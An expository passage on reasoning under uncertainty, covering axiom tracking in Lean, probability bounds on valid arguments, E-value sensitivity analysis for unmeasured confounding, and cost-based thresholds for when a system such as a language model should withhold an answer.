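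Lean's list shows which axioms a proof uses, but not which ones are necessary to prove the theorem. Another proof might avoid the axiom of choice, and finding out takes the kind of work that Harrington and Friedman did for determinacy. Lean also doesn't check whether the axioms are true or consistent. If someone adds a contradictory axiom, Lean will accept a proof of any statement from it, though a reader can see the axiom in the list.

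When the premises do have probabilities, the list gives a minimum for the conclusion. If the conclusion follows from premises with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its own probability is at least

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + …].

If a valid argument has three premises with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, its conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.65, however the premises are related. With twenty premises at 0.95 each, this minimum falls to zero. A long valid argument can therefore give very little support to its conclusion even if every premise looks strong.

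A second argument from different premises gives a conclusion some protection if one of the original premises turns out to be unreliable. In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer described a program that stores, for each conclusion, all the known sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. If the user withdraws an assumption, the program keeps every conclusion that has a set without that assumption. Similarly, someone who came to doubt the original proofs of the prime number theorem could still rely on the elementary ones.

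Lean can list every axiom a proof uses because each step of the proof is explicit. A language model can also list the premises of an argument, but they may not be the ones that determined its answer. If the model writes the argument as a Lean proof, readers can judge the proof and its axioms without knowing how the model found it.

### How wrong a premise would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how far a premise could be from the truth before the conclusion would change, without requiring a probability for the premise. In the drug example, the two reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 8 = 12, so the drug is more likely than not to work if its prior probability is above 1/13, or about 8 percent. People who disagree about whether the prior should be 10 or 30 percent can still agree that the drug probably works.

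Medical researchers often use such an analysis for a premise their data can't test. Suppose people who take a supplement develop a disease twice as often as people who don't, a risk ratio of 2. The supplement may cause the disease, but the groups may also differ in something nobody measured, such as diet. To conclude that the supplement is harmful, researchers must assume that no such hidden difference explains the result.

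In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a number called the E-value to show how strong the hidden factor would have to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

With RR = 2, this gives 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden factor could explain the whole result only if it were associated with both the supplement and the disease by risk ratios of at least 3.41 each, or if one association were weaker and the other stronger. The formula comes from a limit on how large a risk ratio a hidden factor can create by itself. If its associations with the supplement and the disease are x and y, the limit is

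x × y / (x + y − 1).

When x and y are both 3.41, the limit is 2. When x is 3, y must be at least 4 for the limit to reach 2, and when x is 2 or less, no value of y is large enough. A factor with x = y = 1.5 could account for a risk ratio of at most 1.125, leaving a ratio of at least 2/1.125, or about 1.8, for the supplement.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used similar reasoning about smoking in 1959. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that genes might make some people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that a factor explaining the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of such a factor, and one that strong would probably have been noticed.

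The E-value doesn't show whether a hidden factor exists, so a value of 3.41 may be reassuring in a study that already accounts for age, income and diet, but not in one that accounts for nothing. It also doesn't account for chance. If the risk ratio of 2 has a margin of error that extends down to 1.2, a hidden factor with associations of about 1.7 would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect. The E-value covers only one premise, so a study with badly measured data could have a high E-value and still be wrong.

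### When to withhold an answer

Even a well-estimated probability doesn't settle whether a system should answer. That depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering is worthwhile if the probability of being right is above

c / (1 + c).

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80 percent, and the system should not state that Drug C works when the probability is only 75 percent. Many tests of language models give both a wrong answer and no answer zero points. The threshold is then zero, so a model trained to do well on such tests has no reason to withhold a guess.

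A single probability may not show how much it depends on an uncertain premise. If reasonable priors for the drug range from 5 to 40 percent, its probability after both reports ranges from 39 to 89 percent. This range includes the 80 percent threshold, so the decision depends on the prior. The system could give the range and explain where it comes from, which would be more useful than giving only the 75 percent estimate or no answer.

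Weight matters when the system can wait for more evidence. Suppose it should bet on heads only if the probability is above 0.6. After one head in two tosses, 16 more tosses may well change the decision, since 12 heads among them would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.70. After 20 heads in 40 tosses, the same result would raise it from 0.5 to only 0.57. Waiting is therefore more useful when the belief has little weight. If the system has to decide at once, it shouldn't bet on heads in either case.

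Bengio and colleagues define accuracy in a way that allows for withholding judgment. Their classifier returns "True" if the Predictor's probability is close to 1, "False" if it is close to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. The most worrying errors are overconfident ones, such as when the Predictor gives a probability above 95 percent and the ideal posterior gives one below 90 percent. They prove that these errors become rare with enough training, assuming that the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior. If it doesn't, the classifier may return "True" or "False" when it should return "Unknown."

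Too much caution is also a failure, because a system that always answers "Unknown" is useless even though it is never wrong. Recording the source separately from the claim helps to avoid this. Even if a system can't tell whether Drug C works, it can state with confidence that the company claimed in March 2024 that the drug works and that a hospital reported a successful trial.
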